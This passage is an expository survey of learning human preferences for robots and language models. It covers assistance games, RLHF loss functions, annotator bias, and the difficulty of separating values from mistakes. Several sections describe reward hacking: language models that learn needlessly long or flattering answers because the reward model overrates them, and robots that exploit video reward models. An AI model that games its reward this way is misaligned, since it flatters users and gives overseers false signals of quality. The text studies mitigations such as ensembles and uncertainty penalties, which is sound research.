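### From four recipes to a house

Until recently, assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

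A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, and it had to learn what the person wanted and how to act on it at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of actions. The program is a variant of the one in AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go better than any human.

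The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. An approximation of the Boltzmann model finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%.

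In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with the human expert, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

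This is good evidence that a robot can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about a goal, but weaker evidence about teaching, because the assistant learned to respond to a fixed model of the person. That model could learn any teaching behavior in the recorded sessions, half of which involved a human assistant, but its strategy did not change as the AI assistant improved. Building houses also has an unusually clear reward, since every block is either right or wrong.

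The two-sided problem is still hard. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over everything the robot might come to believe takes too long for live use. The paper gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the robot and the person each an efficient algorithm for a repeated version of the game, but its guarantees depend on the person following theirs.

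### The person's picture of the robot

To teach well, a person has to know roughly what the robot already believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can work this out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any misjudgement as noise in the person's choices. Merker and colleagues' study casts doubt on the idea that people can infer the robot's beliefs, because people who had watched the robot's planned path often misidentified what it was unsure about.

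Such misunderstandings can cause errors that don't average out. Suppose someone wrongly thinks the robot already knows to avoid the laptop, and so doesn't demonstrate it. A pragmatic robot may conclude that the laptop doesn't matter, since a teacher who cared would have shown it. A literal robot infers less from the same omission. This problem is easier in Minecraft, because the assistant's guesses appear as blocks that the person can see and knock down. With a robot arm, the person can see much less of what the robot has inferred.

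People who understand the robot well may also have reasons to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each person first shows the robot what they like by choosing among some options, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total reward. A person can shift the result in their favour by exaggerating their preferences, but to do so they have to choose options they like less during the demonstration. The paper examined how far this discourages exaggeration.

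### Changing the answers instead of the model

Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might work better if people find them easier to teach. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* goes further and tries to make people answer preference queries the way the algorithm assumes. The experiments used a delivery game with a known points system, like the one in Knox and colleagues' work on regret. The researchers tried to steer people towards judging clips by either summed reward or regret, and compared their answers with a control group's.

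| What the researchers did | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Did answers fit the rule better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under the rule | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the rule | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
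| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Displaying the scores requires knowing the true reward, so only the other methods could work in practice. Rewording the question takes the least effort. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to target summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to target regret. But in a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up moved their answers significantly towards regret, which wasn't the target.

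Fatigue may explain why people who had learned to use regret did not carry it over to a new game, since they found it harder to focus than those who had learned to use summed reward. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

The groups are small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment because they misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention. The last column is also based on reading performance curves, not on a statistical test. So the study is fairly clear evidence that training changes people's answers, but weaker evidence that this leads to better rewards.

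The method might change the preferences it is supposed to measure. The researchers say they want to change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't confirm that the reward function stays the same, because the participants learned the points system from the researchers and so had no preferences of their own for the training to distort.

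When the researchers asked trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, the average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret but only 4.2 for summed reward. Many in the summed-reward group were apparently giving answers they didn't fully endorse. In a game, a researcher can check the result against the true score. If a robot's owner learned to judge only immediate outcomes, they might approve a clip that ends just before the cup reaches the laptop, and the robot would have to learn about the laptop from other clips.

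People may also give distorted answers when left alone. The paper cites studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm they thought the system should have. The paper also suggests collecting separate sets of answers under different rules. Summed reward reflects that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a bad decision, and a robot could learn from both.

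## Does the approach carry over to language models?

Chatbot developers also ask people to make comparisons, but between texts instead of movements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

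### One β and one best guess

Training the reward model means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each comparison, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The σ term is the Boltzmann probability of picking the chosen answer out of two, with β = 1. The RLHF literature calls it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. So a reward model for text uses the same likelihood as a robot that learns from preference queries. (RLHF papers often use the letter β for the strength of the drift penalty. Here it still means the rationality parameter.)

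RLHF lacks much of the rest of the approach. The Bayesian robots kept a posterior over reward functions, while an ordinary reward model keeps only the best-fitting one, so its scores come with no measure of how far to trust them. In the basic version of RLHF, annotators compare whatever answers the language model generates, rather than pairs chosen because the comparison would be informative. A household robot learns from one owner, but the RLHF loss treats the choices of many annotators as if they came from one person with one β.

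### Trusting biased choices less

Tversky and Kahneman had people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns to favour the wrong answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* by giving each comparison its own β.

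First, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns D into β:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

θ is the score at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A score of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, while a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. Finally, the reward model trains on the usual loss with β put back in:

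loss = −log σ(β × Δ), where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

The derivative of this loss shows how strongly a comparison pulls the two scores apart:

pull = β × [1 − σ(β × Δ)]

The bracket is the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer. When the two scores are equal, the bracket is one half and the pull is β/2. A comparison with β = 0.05 therefore starts with about a twentieth of the influence of one with β = 0.95.

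Suppose that three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one, and that the reward model can score the two answers freely. Starting from equal scores, the sound answer rises if the β of the sound choice is more than three times that of the biased choices. With β = 0.95 for the sound choice and 0.05 for the biased ones, the sound answer finishes about 2.6 points ahead, whereas with β = 1 for everyone it finishes 1.1 points behind. A different shared β would only rescale that gap, so the sound answer would still be behind.

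A low β delays the effect of a biased choice but doesn't cancel it. If every annotator makes the biased choice, the biased answer still gets the higher score after enough training.

Horter and colleagues used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each one to a sound answer and a biased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the comparisons. The untuned language model, Mistral-7B, chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

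| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers after training with β = 1 | Sound answers after training with bias-dependent β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, fixing β at other values or assigning it random values worked about as badly as setting it to 1. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by half a percentage point, which wasn't significant.

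A smaller test used BRU, a set of 205 questions, of which only 21 were for testing. The method got 49.2% right, compared with 9–10% for fixed β, but its lead of 8.3 points over the untuned model wasn't significant. The test also showed that the judge has to score the chosen answer. When it scored only how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, because β was then as low for annotators who had avoided the bias as for those who hadn't.

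These effects are large, but the researchers constructed the biased labels from the test items instead of collecting them from annotators. Each question had a known right answer and at least one sound label. Real annotators compare long answers that may be biased in one paragraph and sensible in the next, often with no right answer to check against.

The method also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the share was at most one point higher. The researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which ones the judge scored backwards, and reversed those scores. When the judge is this accurate, training directly on its choices might work as well, but the paper compares the method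 only with fixed and random values of β.

Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest another limitation. This method mostly discards biased choices, but a robot that knew the person's bias could learn a lot from them. However, the method needs only a rough idea of which choices to distrust, which is much easier to get than a correct model of 29 biases.

### Prospect theory in the loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), train a language model without a separate reward model by using prospect theory, which was applied to robots among pedestrians in the section on human decision-making. The method needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for single answers, which is easier to collect than comparisons between answers.

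For each answer, r is now the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write it since training began. The reference point, z, is roughly the average of r over everything the model might write. Training tries to maximise

value = σ(b × (r − z)) for a good answer, and σ(b × (z − r)) for a bad one

where b sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve is S-shaped, so changes near the reference point count most, as they do in prospect theory.

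Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on comparisons. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

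It's less clear that the psychology explains this. KTO leaves out the exaggeration of small probabilities, because people don't see how likely a language model is to give each answer. It replaces Tversky and Kahneman's value curve with σ, which is easier to optimise. Its default settings also leave out loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO generally worked best when the good examples together counted for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones.

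Another explanation is that wrong labels affect KTO less. Suppose an annotator's label contradicts the model by 5 points. Under the Boltzmann loss with β = 1, the label's pull on the model is 0.99, close to the maximum, so the least plausible labels change the model most. With b = 1, the slope of KTO's curve at the same point is 0.007, so the label has almost no effect. When the researchers replaced σ with log σ, which doesn't flatten for contradicted labels, the mathematics score fell to 42.5%. They give tolerance of noise as one of two explanations for KTO's success, but warn that it can also prevent the model from learning examples that are correct but difficult.

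Tung and colleagues' robot used prospect theory to correct for people's distortions, whereas KTO trains a language model to maximise the distorted value. Horter and colleagues cite KTO as part of a growing effort to model distortions in feedback, but a developer who regards loss aversion as an error would want to correct for it instead.

### Annotation as a survey

Both methods assume that an annotator has a preference and reports it with some distortion. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) questions how developers collect those reports. It describes RLHF as part survey research, because it gathers and combines people's judgements, and part content moderation, because the result decides what a system may say. Developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The paper argues that current pipelines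 fall short as surveys in whether the questions measure what they are meant to, which population the annotators represent, and how the answers are combined and interpreted.

Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question affects the answer, as it did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, the instructions to annotators are part of the question. If annotators are told to prefer cautious answers, the reward model learns from choices that follow this instruction, and nobody can tell from the data whether the annotators would have preferred caution without it.

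People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in RLHF. In their analysis of two datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

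Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistent answers lean in a particular direction. This is a problem for the Boltzmann model, which assumes that somebody with no preference picks each answer half the time, so that their choices cancel out over many comparisons. A lower β would reduce these annotators' influence, but the reward model would still treat their lean as weak evidence of what people want.

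### Putting the uncertainty back

A language model in training will find answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them, such as answers that are needlessly long or flatter the user. This is a form of reward hacking, also known as overoptimisation. A reward model that tracked its uncertainty could score answers lower when that uncertainty is high.

The most common way to estimate that uncertainty is again an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining their scores, which can rank the same two answers differently:

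| | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours answer A, although one model gives it a very low score. The other two rules favour B.

In the experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. One test generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Overoptimisation did not occur when the scores were combined by taking the lowest or by penalising variance, but it did occur with the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty.

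Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make similar errors. For example, if annotators tend to mistake length for quality, all five models will probably overrate long answers and their scores will agree. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained members shared some errors.

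Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify the cautious rules. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best plan uses the average reward under the posterior, which corresponds to the mean in the table. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one Bayesian derivation of RLHF even raises the scores of uncertain answers. They obtain caution by adding an imaginary adversary, who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price for doing so. The result is

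cautious score = −c × log(average of exp(−r / c))

where c sets the price. For answer A, the cautious score is 1.8 with c = 10, −0.4 with c = 1 and −1.8 with c = 0.1. It approaches the mean as c grows and the lowest score as c shrinks. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, so all three rules in the table are versions of one formula.

The paper is purely theoretical, but it helps to explain the purpose of caution. A designer who trusted the posterior would have no reason to imagine an adversary, so the rules make sense as protection against a posterior that is wrong. They work only where the reward models disagree. The variance is also only a rough guide, since with five models its typical error is about 71% of its true value, according to Hahami and colleagues.

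Alternatives to ensembles include dropout and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best-fitting weights. Developers usually apply the Laplace approximation to a small part of the network, such as its last layer, much as Zhou and Biyik tracked only 200 directions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared a last-layer Laplace method with dropout and two kinds of ensemble, using language models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The underlying model's size and earlier training mattered most, and the last-layer methods did much better when they started from a model already tuned to score answers.

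These results concern how well the methods predict preferences and how well calibrated they are. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out the later training of a language model, so it doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking. Most of the evidence on that still comes from the ensemble experiments of 2023. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which a Laplace approximation reduced overoptimisation when a system picked the best of several answers. The paper's own reward model infers a posterior from a few examples of what is wanted, which is closer to how a robot learns from its owner.

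### Choosing what to compare

The strongest recent result for uncertainty comes from using it to choose which questions to ask annotators. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters at Google DeepMind. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving its own score, which added less than 5% more parameters. The language model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The algorithm then picked the pair for the annotator to compare, choosing the one where the 100 predictions of which answer the annotator would prefer varied most.

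If half the networks predict a 90% chance that the annotator will prefer the first answer and half predict 10%, the variance is high and the annotator's choice will show which half is right. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the rule avoids the pointless questions that volume removal favoured. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

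The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from updating both models after every batch of 64 comparisons, which helped even without an uncertainty estimate. The paper predicts a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

In the experiment, a larger reward model trained on human feedback replaced the human annotators and also judged the final answers. It made its choices using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, exactly as the learning algorithm assumed. The researchers argue that this simulator is complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But it did not simulate changing moods, missing opinions or disagreement between annotators, so the saving with real annotators could be much smaller. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*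 (2025) takes a similar approach with a Laplace approximation, and mixes informative comparisons with comparisons between answers that already look good.

### When annotators disagree

More data narrows a posterior but doesn't resolve disagreements between people. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a brief, confident answer about a medicine to a longer one, by 2 points. The other 40% know that the brief answer omits a dangerous side effect and prefer the longer one by 10 points. On average, the longer answer is better by 2.8 points. But with β = 1, about 53% of choices will favour the brief answer, because each comparison records one choice, however strong the preference. A standard reward model therefore scores the brief answer slightly higher, and more comparisons would only make that ranking more certain.

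*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as what the annotator knows about the side effect. It proposes learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and developers can then train the language model to avoid answers that some people would rate very badly.

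The 53% could equally come from a population that hardly cares which answer it gets, so this one comparison isn't enough to detect the disagreement. The method has to infer it from patterns across many comparisons. The paper leaves open when the method recovers the right distribution.

Hahami and colleagues describe two later methods that develop the same idea. One, from 2024, learns the whole distribution and trains the language model on its lower end. The other, from 2025, penalises answers with a wide distribution. *RewardUQ* separates methods like these, which estimate how much the choices vary, from methods that estimate how much the reward model has yet to learn. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. If annotators disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences should count, so a developer needs to know which kind is high.

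Deployed systems already reflect such decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that current pipelines differ strikingly in how they select and instruct annotators and combine their judgements, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosures are too limited for outsiders to evaluate how deployed systems treat differing values. The DeepMind experiment used prompts from an internal collection that the company routinely uses in training, but this does not show whether its products learn from people in this way.

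## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Their moves might show which, since a good player trying to lose could do it much faster. But suppose they always play the worst move on the board. They could want to lose and be choosing perfectly, or want to win and be choosing as badly as possible. Both explanations predict every move equally well, so watching more games can't show which is right.

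The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. Its predictions depend only on β times the reward, so a person with β = 3 who gets 1 from keeping the cup away from the laptop behaves the same as a person with β = −3 who gets −1. Roboticists exclude the second person by requiring β to be at least zero, which is a sensible assumption about people but one that no behaviour could confirm.

### Every reward function fits

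Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in general. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The robot sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the planner and the reward function. If somebody always keeps the cup away from the laptop, all of these pairs fit:

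| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To keep the cup away from the laptop | They take the best option |
| To bring the cup close to the laptop | They take the worst option |
| Nothing at all | They follow a fixed habit, whatever they want |
| To do whatever they in fact do | They take the option with the highest immediate reward |

The habit in the third row proves the general result. A planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function, is compatible with every reward function, so we cannot rule any out from behaviour alone.

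The ambiguity Ng and Russell found was milder, because seeing an optimal person in more environments narrows the range of possible rewards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and still cannot choose between the rows. Whatever plan the robot follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward function that fits the behaviour.

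### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Their argument against it goes as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
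2. The fixed habit is just the program for the behaviour plus a few lines setting the reward to zero, so it is close to the shortest pair possible.
3. A sensible pair must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. This takes extra information, so the sensible pair is longer.

If the sensible pair takes 100 more bits to describe than the habit, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit makes the sensible pair 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Observing the behaviour can't offset this, because both pairs predict it perfectly.

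The third step is a conjecture and the easiest to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a description of human bias needs. For example, it would have to include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But if resource rationality could derive all such biases from a few limits on memory and time, the sensible pair might be short after all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could work in theory, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

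A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both the reward function and the planner in the sensible pair takes almost no extra code, so the true reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that penalise slow programs, and concluded that these don't solve the problem either.

They conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what somebody else wanted and where that person went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence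 as a sign that he has the better hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. An onlooker could learn more by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she then chooses the action that gets her what she wants.

### How much does the designer have to assume?

Every robot is built on some assumptions, so the practical question is how strong they have to be. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) specifies the kinds of mistake people make and uses Bayes' rule to infer the details. The simulated person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may also discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward d steps away at only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. The algorithm infers the person's preferences, beliefs, k and amount of random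 error together.

Suppose donuts are worth 4 to someone, a meal at a vegetarian café two steps beyond the donut shop is worth 6, and k = 1. Five steps before the donut shop, the café looks better, at 6/8 = 0.75 against 4/6 = 0.67. At the shop door, the donuts are worth 4 and the café only 6/3 = 2, so the person buys donuts. A naive person doesn't foresee this, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

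An observer can use this model to infer a person's values from their actions. If somebody passes a nearer branch of the donut chain, heads for the café and then stops for donuts, the café must be worth more than 5.3 to them, because they set out for it, and less than 12, because they gave in. A model without temptation would have to treat the change of course as a random error.

In one of the paper's cases, a person goes to the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way to the café. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that they prefer donuts. But 54% of 50 people is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and the 0.59 depends on how much random error the researchers allowed for beforehand.

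The algorithm also makes a normative assumption, that the undiscounted value is the real preference and the pull of nearby donuts is a mistake. Many people would agree, and Evans and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wishes they could quit. But someone who thinks people should enjoy donuts when they come across them could conclude from the same walk that the long route was the mistake.

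Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to model how a person plans, without telling it which biases to expect. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the robot is given the person's reward function for some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network first learns to plan optimally and then adapts to the person.

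They tested this on randomly generated grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward function. The ranges in it cover two ways of training.

| How the robot models the person | Average over all demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator | Perfect demonstrator's moves predicted correctly in new layouts |
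|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes they are optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network that starts out optimal, then adapts | 85–86% | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Network that adapts without that start | −4 to 3% | −4 to 3% | 63–72% |
| Exact calculation that assumes they are optimal | 72% | 98% | 26% |

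Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning calculation with a network. The full results are more mixed. The exact calculation did best for all six demonstrators who made no random errors. Among the six who made random errors, it earned only 9% for two, and the network trained on known rewards beat it for five.

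The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the assumption that people are roughly competent, the network predicted behaviour at least as well as the other networks, but the reward functions it inferred were almost worthless. The exact calculation recovered by far the best reward function, even though it was the worst at predicting the perfect demonstrator's moves. Those predictions were poor partly because several moves are often equally good. A designer who chose between these models by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one.

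The assumptions that worked are modest, but they may not always hold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. To know the reward for some tasks, researchers usually have to tell people what to aim for, and people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own aims. The method also used 8,000 demonstrations.

Improvement over time can also help distinguish a person's values from their mistakes. A chess player who loses less often with practice probably wants to win. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes either that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero or that they approach Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For each assumption, the paper proves either that some algorithms can learn the person's preferences or that no such guarantee is possible.

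### Checking an answer nobody can see

Like the robot, researchers who test these methods can't observe a person's true reward function, so they use various substitutes.

| Substitute for the true reward | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function of a simulated person | Whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and how it fails when they don't | Whether real people behave that way |
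| An objective that researchers assign to real people | Whether real pushes, demonstrations and answers can convey a known goal | Whether the method would find preferences that people brought with them |
| People's own ratings of the result | Whether they like what the robot does | Whether they have overlooked something |
| Other people's guesses about what somebody wants | Whether the method agrees with common sense | Whether common sense is right |

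Most evidence on biases comes from simulated people, and most evidence that robots can learn from real people comes from studies that assigned participants their objectives, such as Merker and colleagues' study with 12 participants. Of these substitutes, only ratings draw on what participants themselves want. But rating is also behaviour, so the same biases can affect it. Someone who forgot about the laptop while teaching the robot may forget about it again while rating the result. Evans and colleagues used human judges because people have a lot of practice guessing what others want. They also listed as a priority finding an alternative to that standard, since the judges presumably share the normative assumptions that the algorithm is supposed to justify.

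Many recent robots learn from general-purpose reward models, which use video to score how well a robot is doing. A common test checks whether the score rises steadily during a video of an expert, but this test can miss serious faults. A model can pass it by rewarding anything that looks like progress, even if the robot knocks over a bowl on the way.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) instead used human ratings from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites run robots on tasks of their choice and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They gave three reward models videos of the attempts and checked how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. The models agreed with the evaluator on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping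 a whiteboard. In one video, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, and two of the models kept raising its score.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists almost entirely of successful attempts. Many reward functions fit a set of successes, including one that rewards all progress and ignores everything else. More data can reduce this ambiguity, unlike the one between values and mistakes, if it includes failures and people's verdicts on them. When the researchers gave one of the models written descriptions of typical failures, its accuracy barely changed. Adding videos of real failures raised it by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding frame-by-frame scores for those failures raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

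Tian and colleagues argue that if a reward model has seen only successes, it is very hard to work out how often it mistakes a failure for a success. This is a problem for a possible Bayesian solution, which is to make the model uncertain about behaviour it has never seen. Larger models don't seem to be the answer either. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that larger and smaller models from the same series scored about the same. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a reward model that is accurate on existing recordings is still vulnerable to reward hacking once a robot trains against it.

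Human ratings are a substitute here too. Tian and colleagues treat them as the truth, but the evaluators were judging a robot on a test task, and someone who has to live with the robot might mind different things.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Everything so far assumes that people have a reward function, even if nobody can observe it. Some psychological findings cast doubt on that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values. These results may mean that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of recalling one they already had.

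Anchoring would be a problem for a robot that learns by asking. Suppose someone would pay 10 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and 20 after thinking of a high one. A robot that asks many times and averages the answers might become very confident that the person values the wine at 15. But that figure depends on how often the person thought of a low or high number before answering.

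Horter and colleagues, whose method reduces the influence of biased answers, assume that each distorted answer hides a true preference, which is what the person would have said without the bias. In the wine example, this is the price the person would name if they hadn't thought of a number first. They would presumably name a price, but they may have constructed that one too, from whatever else was on their mind.

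Some preferences depend less than others on how a question is asked. Most people won't want coffee on their keyboard, whatever order the questions come in. A robot can ask about the same thing in several ways and treat consistent answers as evidence of a preference, and inconsistent ones as a sign that there may be nothing definite to learn. It could also include the wording in its human model and estimate how much each version of a question shifts the answers. That would help, but the designer would still have to decide which version leaves the preference undistorted, so the identification problem would remain.

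### Can one number stand for what matters?

Another objection is that people have stable preferences, but these do not amount to values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and call the view they oppose "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises that view as three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to data about preferences is a sound way to make them safe.

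Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them about language models, so their finding is weaker evidence about robotics. But roboticists also often use preferences in place of values.

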